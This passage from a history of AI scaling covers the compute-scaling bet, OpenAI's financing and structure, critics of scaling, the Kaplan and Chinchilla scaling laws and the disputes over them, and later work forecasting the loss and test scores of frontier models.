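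Within a week of Sutton's essay, the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still supplying knowledge, but now through the design of the network and the choice of training data. A convolutional network recognises a cat anywhere in a photograph because a person designed it to treat every part of the image alike. Sutton acknowledges in his essay that modern vision systems keep this feature. The two views are compatible if a little well-chosen structure helps and a lot eventually gets in the way, but researchers can't use the history to determine in advance how much is too much.

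Sutton also picked his cases from fields where computing-heavy methods had already succeeded, and nobody has counted the failures alongside the successes. His lesson differs from the scaling bet because it relies on computing power getting cheaper by itself. That favours patience and general methods, but it doesn't imply that a company should spend a thousand times more on next year's model.

Sutton might not count large language models as an example of his lesson, though many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* in their favour. Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, describes him as unconvinced by them. In Patel's paraphrase, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and special training environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

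### AI and Compute

In May 2018, Amodei and Danny Hernandez published an analysis for OpenAI called *AI and Compute*. They estimated the compute behind the best-known results since 2012 and found that it rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months for just over five years. Chip progress at its traditional pace, a doubling every two years, would have given only about a sixfold rise in that time, which suggests that most of the increase came from spending more.

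Most of the growth in training compute came from people using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying chips better suited to neural networks. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that training one network on many GPUs was uncommon until about 2014, but that by 2017 new methods could keep very large clusters busy. They expected several more years of fast growth and advised policymakers to prepare for much more capable systems.

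But this kind of growth has to stop, because budgets are limited. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, spending must still rise nearly ninefold a year. Starting from a $10 million run at the end of 2017, a single run would have cost more than US GDP by late 2024. Ryan Carey made this argument more carefully in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018) and gave the trend at most another 3.5 to 10 years. Amodei and Hernandez had themselves pointed out that cost would eventually limit it.

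The pace slowed much sooner than the limit required. *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that GPT-3 used only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, although it came out two and a half years later. At the 2018 rate, the record would have grown about 500-fold in that time. One reason is that the original trend ended with an outlier, AlphaGo Zero, which was exceptionally expensive for its day. A line drawn through the record-holders is very sensitive to where the last one lies.

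Sevilla, Heim and colleagues later analyzed many more systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They estimated that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, and about every ten months for the largest models since 2015. Doubling every six months is the fourfold yearly growth that Forethought cites. Over five years, compute would grow about a thousandfold at that rate, but 200,000-fold at the 2018 rate. *AI and Compute* was right that compute was growing far faster than chips were improving, but anyone who planned around its exact rate would have greatly overestimated the growth.

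### How OpenAI's compute bill changed the company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its co-founders Brockman and Sam Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk persuaded them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) put the donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. According to the same post, the founders began calculating in early 2017 how much compute human-level AI might need, and realised they would have to raise billions of dollars a year.

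The documents from 2017 broadly support this account, though the sums were smaller at first. In the July email, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially from there, but thought AGI could ultimately be built "with less than $10B in hardware". He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, already had about 100,000 GPUs. Nine days later Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and work on both research and hardware.

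In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat top players at one-on-one Dota 2, and Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step. The founders then spent six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he would have appointed four of twelve directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each. Talks collapsed in September, after Brockman and Sutskever wrote that this structure could give one person absolute control over AGI.

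Besides the need for compute, the prospect of financial returns had been influencing Brockman and Sutskever's decisions, as they admitted to Musk. In private notes from that month, quoted by Fortune (2026), Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The need for money was also not yet urgent. In notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not make the work go faster at that point. The founders were worried about later years, when they thought they would need $10 billion. According to the same notes, Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that figure.

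By January 2018 everyone involved seems to have accepted that compute would be decisive. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI work at Tesla, wrote to Musk that compute was probably necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. Musk told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and he wanted Tesla to fund it. They refused, and he left in February. In December Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

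OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. The nonprofit kept control, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Branwen later explained that OpenAI changed its structure because it had to earn its own money, while DeepMind had Google's.

Musk's lawsuit over this change reached a jury in 2026. Sutskever testified that May, and *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes his reasoning: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." He was recalling events years later and had a financial stake, but his account agrees with what he wrote in 2017. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). A verdict on those grounds does not settle which motive mattered most.

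### Why others doubted it

The sceptics had read the same results and generally agreed that larger networks would do better on benchmarks, but they doubted that these gains would amount to general intelligence.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, listed ten problems with deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He argued that networks needed far more examples than people do, transferred poorly to changed situations, and had no natural way to represent sentence structure or to tell causes from correlations. He wanted to combine them with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In January 2020 he tested GPT-2 on simple stories. Given a story in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, it placed the clothes at the person's mother's house. Marcus thought such errors showed that the model had learned which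 words go together but had no picture of the situation. A believer in scale could answer that a better model of the words would need such a picture, and that GPT-2 was still small. Marcus's examples weren't enough to settle the disagreement, because they tested only existing models.

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and had helped invent convolutional networks, made a different objection. In a 2016 talk he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning to predict the world without labels as the cake itself, learning from labels as the icing, and reinforcement learning as only the cherry, because a reward carries so little information. A game that ends in a win or a loss gives the program a single bit, while a video gives it millions to predict. This was a good argument against OpenAI's 2017 plan, which relied on self-play, but a much weaker one against GPT-2, which learns by prediction.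 Branwen borrowed the image to say that the cake was finally rising. But LeCun thought text was the wrong thing to predict. He expected machines to need a model of the physical world, learned largely from sensory data such as video.

François Chollet, a Google engineer, questioned how the field measured intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence if a developer can produce it through unlimited practice. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. OpenAI Five, for example, had practised for the equivalent of tens of thousands of years on a version of Dota 2 with a small fraction of its characters, yet some teams found ways to beat it repeatedly soon after OpenAI let the public play against it. Chollet published a set of visual puzzles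 called ARC, each with only a few examples, to test systems on problems that practice could not prepare them for. His definition clarifies the dispute but doesn't show that scaling will fail. A large model might acquire new skills efficiently because of its enormous earlier training, and a customer may not care how much practice a useful skill took.

The largest laboratories had the money to bet on scale but mostly did not. *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes this to their research cultures. Branwen saw Google Brain as too practical for expensive speculation and willing to build very large models mainly when they might improve a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind held a weak scaling hypothesis, and Google's secure funding let it work for another decade or two on the algorithms it thought were missing. It would spend heavily once it had a method that clearly worked, as with AlphaZero,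 but otherwise preferred gradual progress on standard sets of games. OpenAI had fewer people and less money. It would probably lose to DeepMind if it used the same approach, so it gave up little by gambling on a different one.

That last point weakens OpenAI's choice as evidence that scale was likely to work, because a small laboratory with poor alternatives might reasonably bet on scale even if success was fairly unlikely. Branwen noted that five months after GPT-3 no other group had announced a comparable model, but this evidence was incomplete. DeepMind's own documentation dates Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to December 2020, although the laboratory did not announce it for another year.

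### Forecasts that people forgot

Branwen's essay, written in 2020 after GPT-3 came out, names a few people who had foreseen the success of scaling, including Moravec, Legg, Sutskever and Amodei. To judge how good their reasons were, one would also need to consider people who were equally confident in 2010 about an approach that failed, and hardly anyone remembers them.

Sutskever's emails allow a partial check because they include his failed forecasts as well as his successful ones. In July 2017 he expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing. By July 2020 only the chatbots were close. He also expected OpenAI to completely solve adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network, by the end of August 2017, but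 they remained a problem for years. OpenAI's robot hand manipulated a Rubik's cube in 2019, but the company closed its robotics team in 2021, partly for lack of data.

The predicted route to AGI was also wrong. Sutskever expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI by experimenting with programs that compete in a simulated world, and in January 2018 Brockman still described self-play as OpenAI's credible path. Language barely appears in either plan. In December 2018, Altman still listed Dota and robot hands first in an update to Musk, then said he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot in the coming year. The believers were right that more compute would produce better results, but mostly wrong about which projects would benefit. Their belief survived because it was general enough to apply to another project when one stalled, which made it useful for directing research and hard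 to refute.

Even some people who hoped to see a clear trend in the large systems did not see one. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, several companies trained language models with 8 to 17 billion parameters. Branwen, who followed these models closely and knew of the first scaling papers, thought the results showed that the gains from scale were starting to shrink, and expected that at around 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further.

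## Language-model scaling laws, GPT-3 and the correction of 2022

In January 2020 a group at OpenAI published measurements that made the belief in scale precise enough for a laboratory to plan with. Four months later, GPT-3 showed that the trend held far beyond the models the group had measured. In 2022 DeepMind found that the group's main advice on how to allocate compute was wrong, and that the largest models of the day had been trained on far too little text for their size.

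### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues, including Radford and Amodei, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They excluded embeddings, a table with a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, from their parameter counts. The trends looked much cleaner without them, but excluding them caused problems later.

They measured the effect of each resource while keeping the others from limiting the result. For parameters, they trained networks of many sizes on the whole dataset until the networks had nearly stopped improving. For data, they trained one network of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller subsets, and ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. For compute, they looked for the best network size at each budget. In all three cases, the loss fell as a power law of the resource they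 varied.

| Limiting resource | Fitted loss | Change from doubling it | Change from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶ | −5% | −16% |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)⁰·⁰⁹⁵ | −6% | −20% |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)⁰·⁰⁵⁰ | −3% | −11% |

The last row counts compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

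These exponents are about as small as the one Baidu had found for predicting words, but the trends now covered six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute. The formulas have no term for irreducible loss, so the predicted loss eventually approaches zero. The group knew this couldn't happen with real text, but saw no sign of the curves levelling off.

The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. With a scaling exponent of 0.076, closing that gap takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. Researchers had spent years arguing over such choices, and this was evidence that a somewhat larger network could make up for a less efficient shape.

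The type of network did matter. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones, apparently because they made less use of the earlier text. This slightly supports the weak scaling hypothesis, because the improvement depended on someone inventing the transformer.

The group also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. Loss was slightly higher on these texts than on text like the training data, but it fell in parallel as the models grew. So the models were learning something more general than patterns specific to one dataset. Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues found similar curves, with an added constant term, for images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems.

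### Train a huge model and stop early

The most influential part of the paper was its advice on how to divide a compute budget. A network improves quickly at first and then slows down as it approaches the best loss its size allows, so the last stretch of training uses a lot of compute for little improvement. A larger network uses more compute per step but reaches the same loss in far fewer steps, while it is still improving quickly.

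Kaplan and colleagues calculated that training should stop when the loss is still about 10 percent above its eventual level. They guessed that researchers usually continued to within 2 percent of that level. Stopping earlier would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute, by training a model with 2.7 times as many parameters for nearly eight times fewer updates.

They concluded that the best model size grows as

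N ∝ C⁰·⁷³

which leaves the number of tokens to grow only as C⁰·²⁷. A laboratory with ten times as much compute should therefore make its model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Baidu's experiments had pointed the other way, with the best network growing more slowly than its dataset.

The advice seems to contradict the table, which shows loss falling faster with data than with parameters, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The data exponent describes a network trained repeatedly on a limited text until it can learn nothing more from it. The advice assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text, which gives larger networks the advantage because they learned more from each token.

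The paper also contained a contradiction, which the group pointed out themselves. Their data formula sets a minimum loss for any network trained on D tokens, however large the network is. If D grows only as about C⁰·²⁶, their estimate for training without repeating any text, that minimum falls roughly as C⁻⁰·⁰²⁵. But in their compute formula the loss falls as C⁻⁰·⁰⁵, twice as steeply, so the formula must eventually predict a loss below the minimum.

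They estimated that the two curves cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, although the scale could easily be off by a factor of ten. They speculated that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. In hindsight, a more mundane explanation for the crossing is that the dataset size they recommended grew too slowly.

### GPT-3 as a test

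GPT-3 was the first serious test of these curves outside the range that had produced them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest is the one people usually mean by GPT-3. Its training compute was about

6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

which agrees with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI reported. A full-length run of the largest network in the earlier study would have taken about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 therefore had more than 100 times as many parameters and used about 270 times as much compute.

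The curve that OpenAI published with GPT-3 is L = 2.57 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁴⁸, with C again in petaflop/s-days. At GPT-3's budget this gives

2.57 × 3,640⁻⁰·⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 1.73

The January formula, extended to the same budget, gives 1.76. The measured losses stayed close to the curve. This was an imperfect test of the forecast, because 1.73 is a point on a fitted line and the two papers measured loss on different text. Still, the formula was public before the result, and the trend could easily have bent over a 270-fold extrapolation. Branwen had wrongly expected the gains to fade at around 100 billion parameters.

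OpenAI's own formula for the best model size gives roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute budget, depending on how one corrects for batch size. OpenAI made GPT-3 smaller than that, which left it a little less undertrained than it might have been.

A loss of 1.73 is measured in natural-log units, while comparisons with human predictions usually use bits. Dividing by 0.693 converts it to 2.5 bits per token. Kaplan and colleagues' text averages 4.3 characters per token, so the loss is about 0.58 bits per character, already below the 0.7 that Branwen's essay gives for people. The comparison is rough because the texts differ and the human figure is an estimate. It also uses an average, which can hide large failures on passages that need reasoning.

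### Learning from a few examples

GPT-3 became famous for few-shot learning rather than for its loss. A user could put a few solved examples of a new task before a question, and the model would often continue the pattern correctly. Despite the name, the model's parameters don't change, and the examples are only part of its input. Earlier language models, including GPT-1, had mostly needed further training for each task.

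*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows the average accuracy of the GPT-3 family over 42 benchmarks. Accuracy rose with model size whether or not the prompt included examples, and rose faster when it included several. On some tasks GPT-3 beat the best specialised systems, which had trained on far more examples, but not on others, such as the SuperGLUE collection of language-understanding tests.

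All eight GPT-3 models were trained on the same number of tokens and had nearly the same design, so their results are good evidence that size caused the improvement. The more common comparison, between GPT-3 and GPT-2, is much weaker evidence because GPT-3 also had more training text (570 gigabytes, compared with 40 for GPT-2).

The scaling laws did not predict this ability. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth changes in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", but they couldn't say which changes would occur or when. A forecaster in early 2020 could have predicted GPT-3's loss to within a few percent, but not whether the model could learn a task from its prompt.

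GPT-3 impressed even people who already knew that models improved with scale. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a workshop on GPT-3, reports that participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from enlarging it and its training data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. One compared the work of scaling up to building a particle accelerator, because it needed so many people with different skills.

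### Chinchilla

Other laboratories also built larger models, but trained them on at most about 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind listed the largest ones in a table. The last row shows the model they trained in response.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
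| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the compute-optimal split in three ways:

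1. They trained networks of each size for four different lengths of time. For every amount of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss. The best size grew as C⁰·⁵⁰.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained networks of many sizes at each. Plotting loss against size gave a valley, since a network that is too small can't learn enough and one that is too large sees too little text before the budget runs out. The bottom of the valley moved as C⁰·⁴⁹.
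3. They fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs. It implied that the best size grows as C⁰·⁴⁶.

All three exponents are close to a half, so parameters and tokens should grow together. With ten times as much compute, a laboratory should make both about three times larger. The fixed-budget method is the most convincing because readers can see the valleys in the raw results without trusting a formula.

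The formula in the last method is

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

It has the same form as the sum that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used in 2019, with one penalty for a limited network and another for limited data. The same balancing rule, αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ, gives the compute-optimal split and makes D proportional to Nᵅᐟᵝ. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the best size grows as

N ∝ Cᵝᐟ⁽ᵅ⁺ᵝ⁾

When α and β are equal, the exponent is exactly a half. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, with A = 406 and B = 411. With these values, Gopher's extra parameters lower its loss by about 0.03 compared with Chinchilla's, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by about 0.09. Chinchilla's loss should therefore be about 0.06 lower, even though it is a quarter of Gopher's size.

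DeepMind tested this prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It chose that size because all three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and Gopher used 5.0 × 10²³. The paper treats the two compute budgets as equal, and the difference is too small to explain the results.

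Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1 percent, compared with Gopher's 54.4 percent. Competitive forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year after the paper came out.

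On Wikipedia text, the loss improved by about 0.08, close to the formula's estimate. The group didn't rely on this number, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test passages. The question-answering results are less affected by this problem. They also show that a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain on exams, and that lowering the loss doesn't require a bigger network.

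The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla used a slightly different optimiser, mix of texts and way of splitting words into tokens. It was also the only large model the group trained to test their theory. The result therefore shows that 70 billion parameters beat 280 billion at this compute budget, but not that 70 billion was better than 50 or 100 billion.

### Why the two papers disagreed

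Both groups trained transformers to predict text and fitted power laws, but their advice led to models of very different sizes. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one is probably right.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Training programs usually lower it gradually to let the network settle, which brings a noticeable improvement near the end. Most of the OpenAI runs followed one schedule of 250,000 steps, or about 130 billion tokens. To estimate what a shorter run would achieve, the OpenAI group used the loss partway through a long one. But the learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached.

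This could easily make the best network size seem to grow too fast with compute. At small compute budgets the best run is short, and because short runs looked worse than they were, the analysis favoured smaller networks trained for longer. There was little distortion at large budgets, where the best run nearly filled the schedule.

Diogo Almeida, who worked on optimisation at OpenAI at the time, revived this explanation in a July 2026 post called *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, and described the fault as a bug. 新智元 covered the post in a sensational Chinese article, *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. Almeida admits to missing the problem too, because the learning-rate schedule looked so deliberate. Kaplan and colleagues had reported that their results were largely independent of the schedule. Almeida considers that true for runs of a fixed length, but not for deciding how long to train.

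The 2020 paper gave some warning of this. The group had compared learning-rate schedules on a network with only 3 million parameters, and noted as a caveat that short runs might benefit from higher learning rates, which it hadn't tried.

But the learning rate may not be the main cause. Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), reproduced OpenAI's result and then corrected one thing at a time. They found three causes:

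- Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the compute in the network's last layer, which turns its output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a small network that layer does much of the work.
- The warm-up was too long. Training programs start with a low learning rate and raise it over the first steps, and OpenAI used 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. A network with 10 million parameters needs only about 200 million tokens at Chinchilla's ratio, so it would be finished an eighth of the way through the warm-up.
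- Batch size and other optimiser settings that suited large networks were bad for small ones.

With these three corrected, Porian and colleagues got close agreement with Chinchilla's result without a carefully matched learning-rate decay. Shortening the warm-up and adjusting the settings improved small models a lot and large ones only slightly, as one would expect if the small models had been held back. This is the best evidence on the question because it comes from new training runs. The runs show that the disagreement can arise without any harm from the learning-rate schedule, though they don't prove that the schedule did no harm in OpenAI's own experiments.

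Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to OpenAI's exclusion of embeddings from its parameter counts, combined with the small scale of its study. One of OpenAI's smallest networks had two layers and represented each token with 128 numbers. It had about 0.4 million parameters without embeddings and 6.8 million with them. One of the largest had about 1.5 billion either way. The larger network was therefore 3,750 times the size of the smaller one by OpenAI's count, but only about 230 times its size in total parameters. Leaving out the embeddings thus makes the best model size appear to grow much faster than it does in total parameters. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study using OpenAI's counting method and scale, they got an exponent close to OpenAI's.

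*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) covers the same dispute and treats scaling laws mainly as a tool for dividing compute between parameters and data. According to 新智元, the survey presents the difference in counting as the mainstream explanation.

Pearce and Song partly describe the same omission as Porian and colleagues, because the last layer is about the same size as the embedding table. In every explanation, the distortion is also worst for the smallest networks. Many of OpenAI's runs used networks with fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. A straight line can closely fit distorted results from small networks and still have the wrong slope.

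### An error in the correction

Chinchilla's third method had a fault of its own. For Gopher's compute budget, it gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, with about 60 training tokens per parameter, three times the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Its reported uncertainty was also strangely small. The exponent's range was 0.454 to 0.455, whereas the fixed-budget method gave a range of 0.462 to 0.534 from many of the same runs.

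In 2024 Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a graph in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper and fitted the formula again. They calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500. The published formula also fitted the points badly, because the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This gave a value so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit.

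The refit changed α from 0.34 to 0.35 and β from 0.28 to 0.37, so the best size grows as C⁰·⁵¹. This brought the faulty method into agreement with the other two and strengthened the advice to grow parameters and tokens together. But fitting the same formula properly also raised the estimated irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82, a larger change than the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Estimates of how close a model is to this minimum should therefore be treated with caution.

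### What survived the correction

The 2020 scaling laws predicted GPT-3's loss well but were a poor guide to how large the model should be. This is possible because a scaling curve describes what happens when researchers keep following the same training recipe. The curve can be smooth even if the recipe wastes compute, and every model that lands on it will seem to confirm the recipe. Only a comparison with a different recipe using the same amount of compute can reveal the waste, and nobody published one on a large scale until DeepMind did.

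Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. Moderate errors in choosing the size therefore waste little compute and are hard to notice.

The fitted formulas suggest that the error was much less wasteful than 新智元 claims when it says that a trillion's worth of computing and two years of the industry's time were lost. With 20 tokens per parameter, a developer could have matched GPT-3's loss using about 40 percent of its compute by DeepMind's original formula, or about 60 percent by the refit. For Gopher the figures are 30 and 50 percent. Training these models therefore took between 1.6 and 3.4 times as much compute as necessary. At the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Forethought cites, that is four to eleven months of progress. The oversized models also needed more compute to run,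 which may have been the greater waste. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a reply to the viral story, more sensibly describes a series of revisions.

The revision also changed the forecast for further scaling. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* notes that the two formulas behave similarly over a certain range and very differently beyond it. In OpenAI's formula, loss falls slowly toward zero, while in DeepMind's it falls faster toward a floor. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, both penalties in DeepMind's formula shrink as C to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.15 (−0.18 with the refit). By the 2020 formula, halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in compute, which Forethought finds very discouraging. By the 2022 formula, halving the loss above that floor takes only about 50 to 90 times as much compute, so the returns look less dismal when measured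 that way.

The 2022 correction was consistent with the belief that more compute would reliably lower the loss. If anything, it was encouraging that so much progress had been made with a poor training recipe. But parameters turned out not to be what mattered, so people who had measured progress by parameter counts, or compared those counts with the number of connections in a brain, had been using the wrong measure.

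The correction also made data a much more serious limit. A millionfold increase in compute required about 42 times as much text under the 2020 advice, but 1,000 times as much under the 2022 advice. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, about 70 times what GPT-3 had used. They suspected that more text would help only if it was high quality. Early believers in scale had liked language partly because text seemed almost unlimited, which was now less certain.

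Even the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter depends on a supply of fresh text, since DeepMind's training runs all used less than one full pass through their dataset. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) found that when the dataset is fixed and compute grows, the best model size keeps increasing, provided that developers repeat the data, constrain the parameters much more strongly to prevent memorisation, and combine several networks. For 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla ratio gives a model of 250 billion parameters, while their formula calls for about 7,000 times as many at 10²⁹ FLOP. That is an enormous extrapolation, and the history of scaling laws is a good reason to distrust it, but it means that big models could again become the better use of compute once fresh text runs out.

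## What frontier models have shown since 2022

By 2022, researchers could forecast a model's loss well, but they had little evidence about which abilities a lower loss would bring. Most of the later evidence comes from commercial models, whose developers publish many test scores but say little about size or data, so controlled comparisons are rare.

### GPT-4's predictions

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes the most ambitious forecast of loss up to that time. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. It fitted a power law plus a constant to the final losses of small models built by the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. By comparison, GPT-3 had tested the 2020 curve over only about a 270-fold increase in compute. OpenAI says it made the forecast shortly after the large run began,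 without looking at partial results, and that GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's coding ability on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in which a solution counts only if it passes automatic tests. OpenAI estimated how often each small model solved a problem over many attempts, then took the logarithm of that pass rate. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 10 percent counts as much as going from 10 to 100, so the trend is visible even in models that rarely solve a problem. The average negative logarithm fell as a power law in compute, and extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute predicted its score well.

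This forecast was much narrower than the one for loss. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph covers one group of 23 problems. Predictions for most of the other groups were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The report also describes a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew. Models had to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, when its outcome suggested the opposite. GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well, which nobody could have predicted from smaller models' results.

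### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, defined an ability as emergent if large models have it but small ones don't, so researchers couldn't predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy at adding three-digit numbers stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then rose sharply. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

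Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

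| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's score can improve steadily with scale under one scoring rule but stay near zero and then shoot up under another. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported by others on the BIG-bench collection appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that requires the right choice from a list. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

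All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but they still matter in practice, because a customer who needs a correct sum gets no value from one that is nearly correct. Some jumps also remain when models get partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues, compared models with up to 32 billion parameters trained on the same data. On several tests, including MMLU, all of them did no better than guessing until their loss fell below about 2.2, and then improved. Model size made little difference among models with the same loss, and the threshold remained under a smoother score. This supports the believers' idea that loss is what matters, but a forecaster still has to find out where each threshold lies.

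### Predicting test scores

Developers now usually predict a test score in two steps. They first forecast the probability the model will assign to the correct answers, which changes smoothly with compute, and then convert that probability into accuracy using an S-shaped curve fitted to existing models. Meta did this for Llama 3 in 2024. Its small training runs used up to 10²² FLOP and the final model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly 4,000 times as much, yet the forecast for a set of school science questions was only slightly too low. Including Meta's older Llama 2 models, which were larger than those in the small runs, made the S-curve easier to fit.

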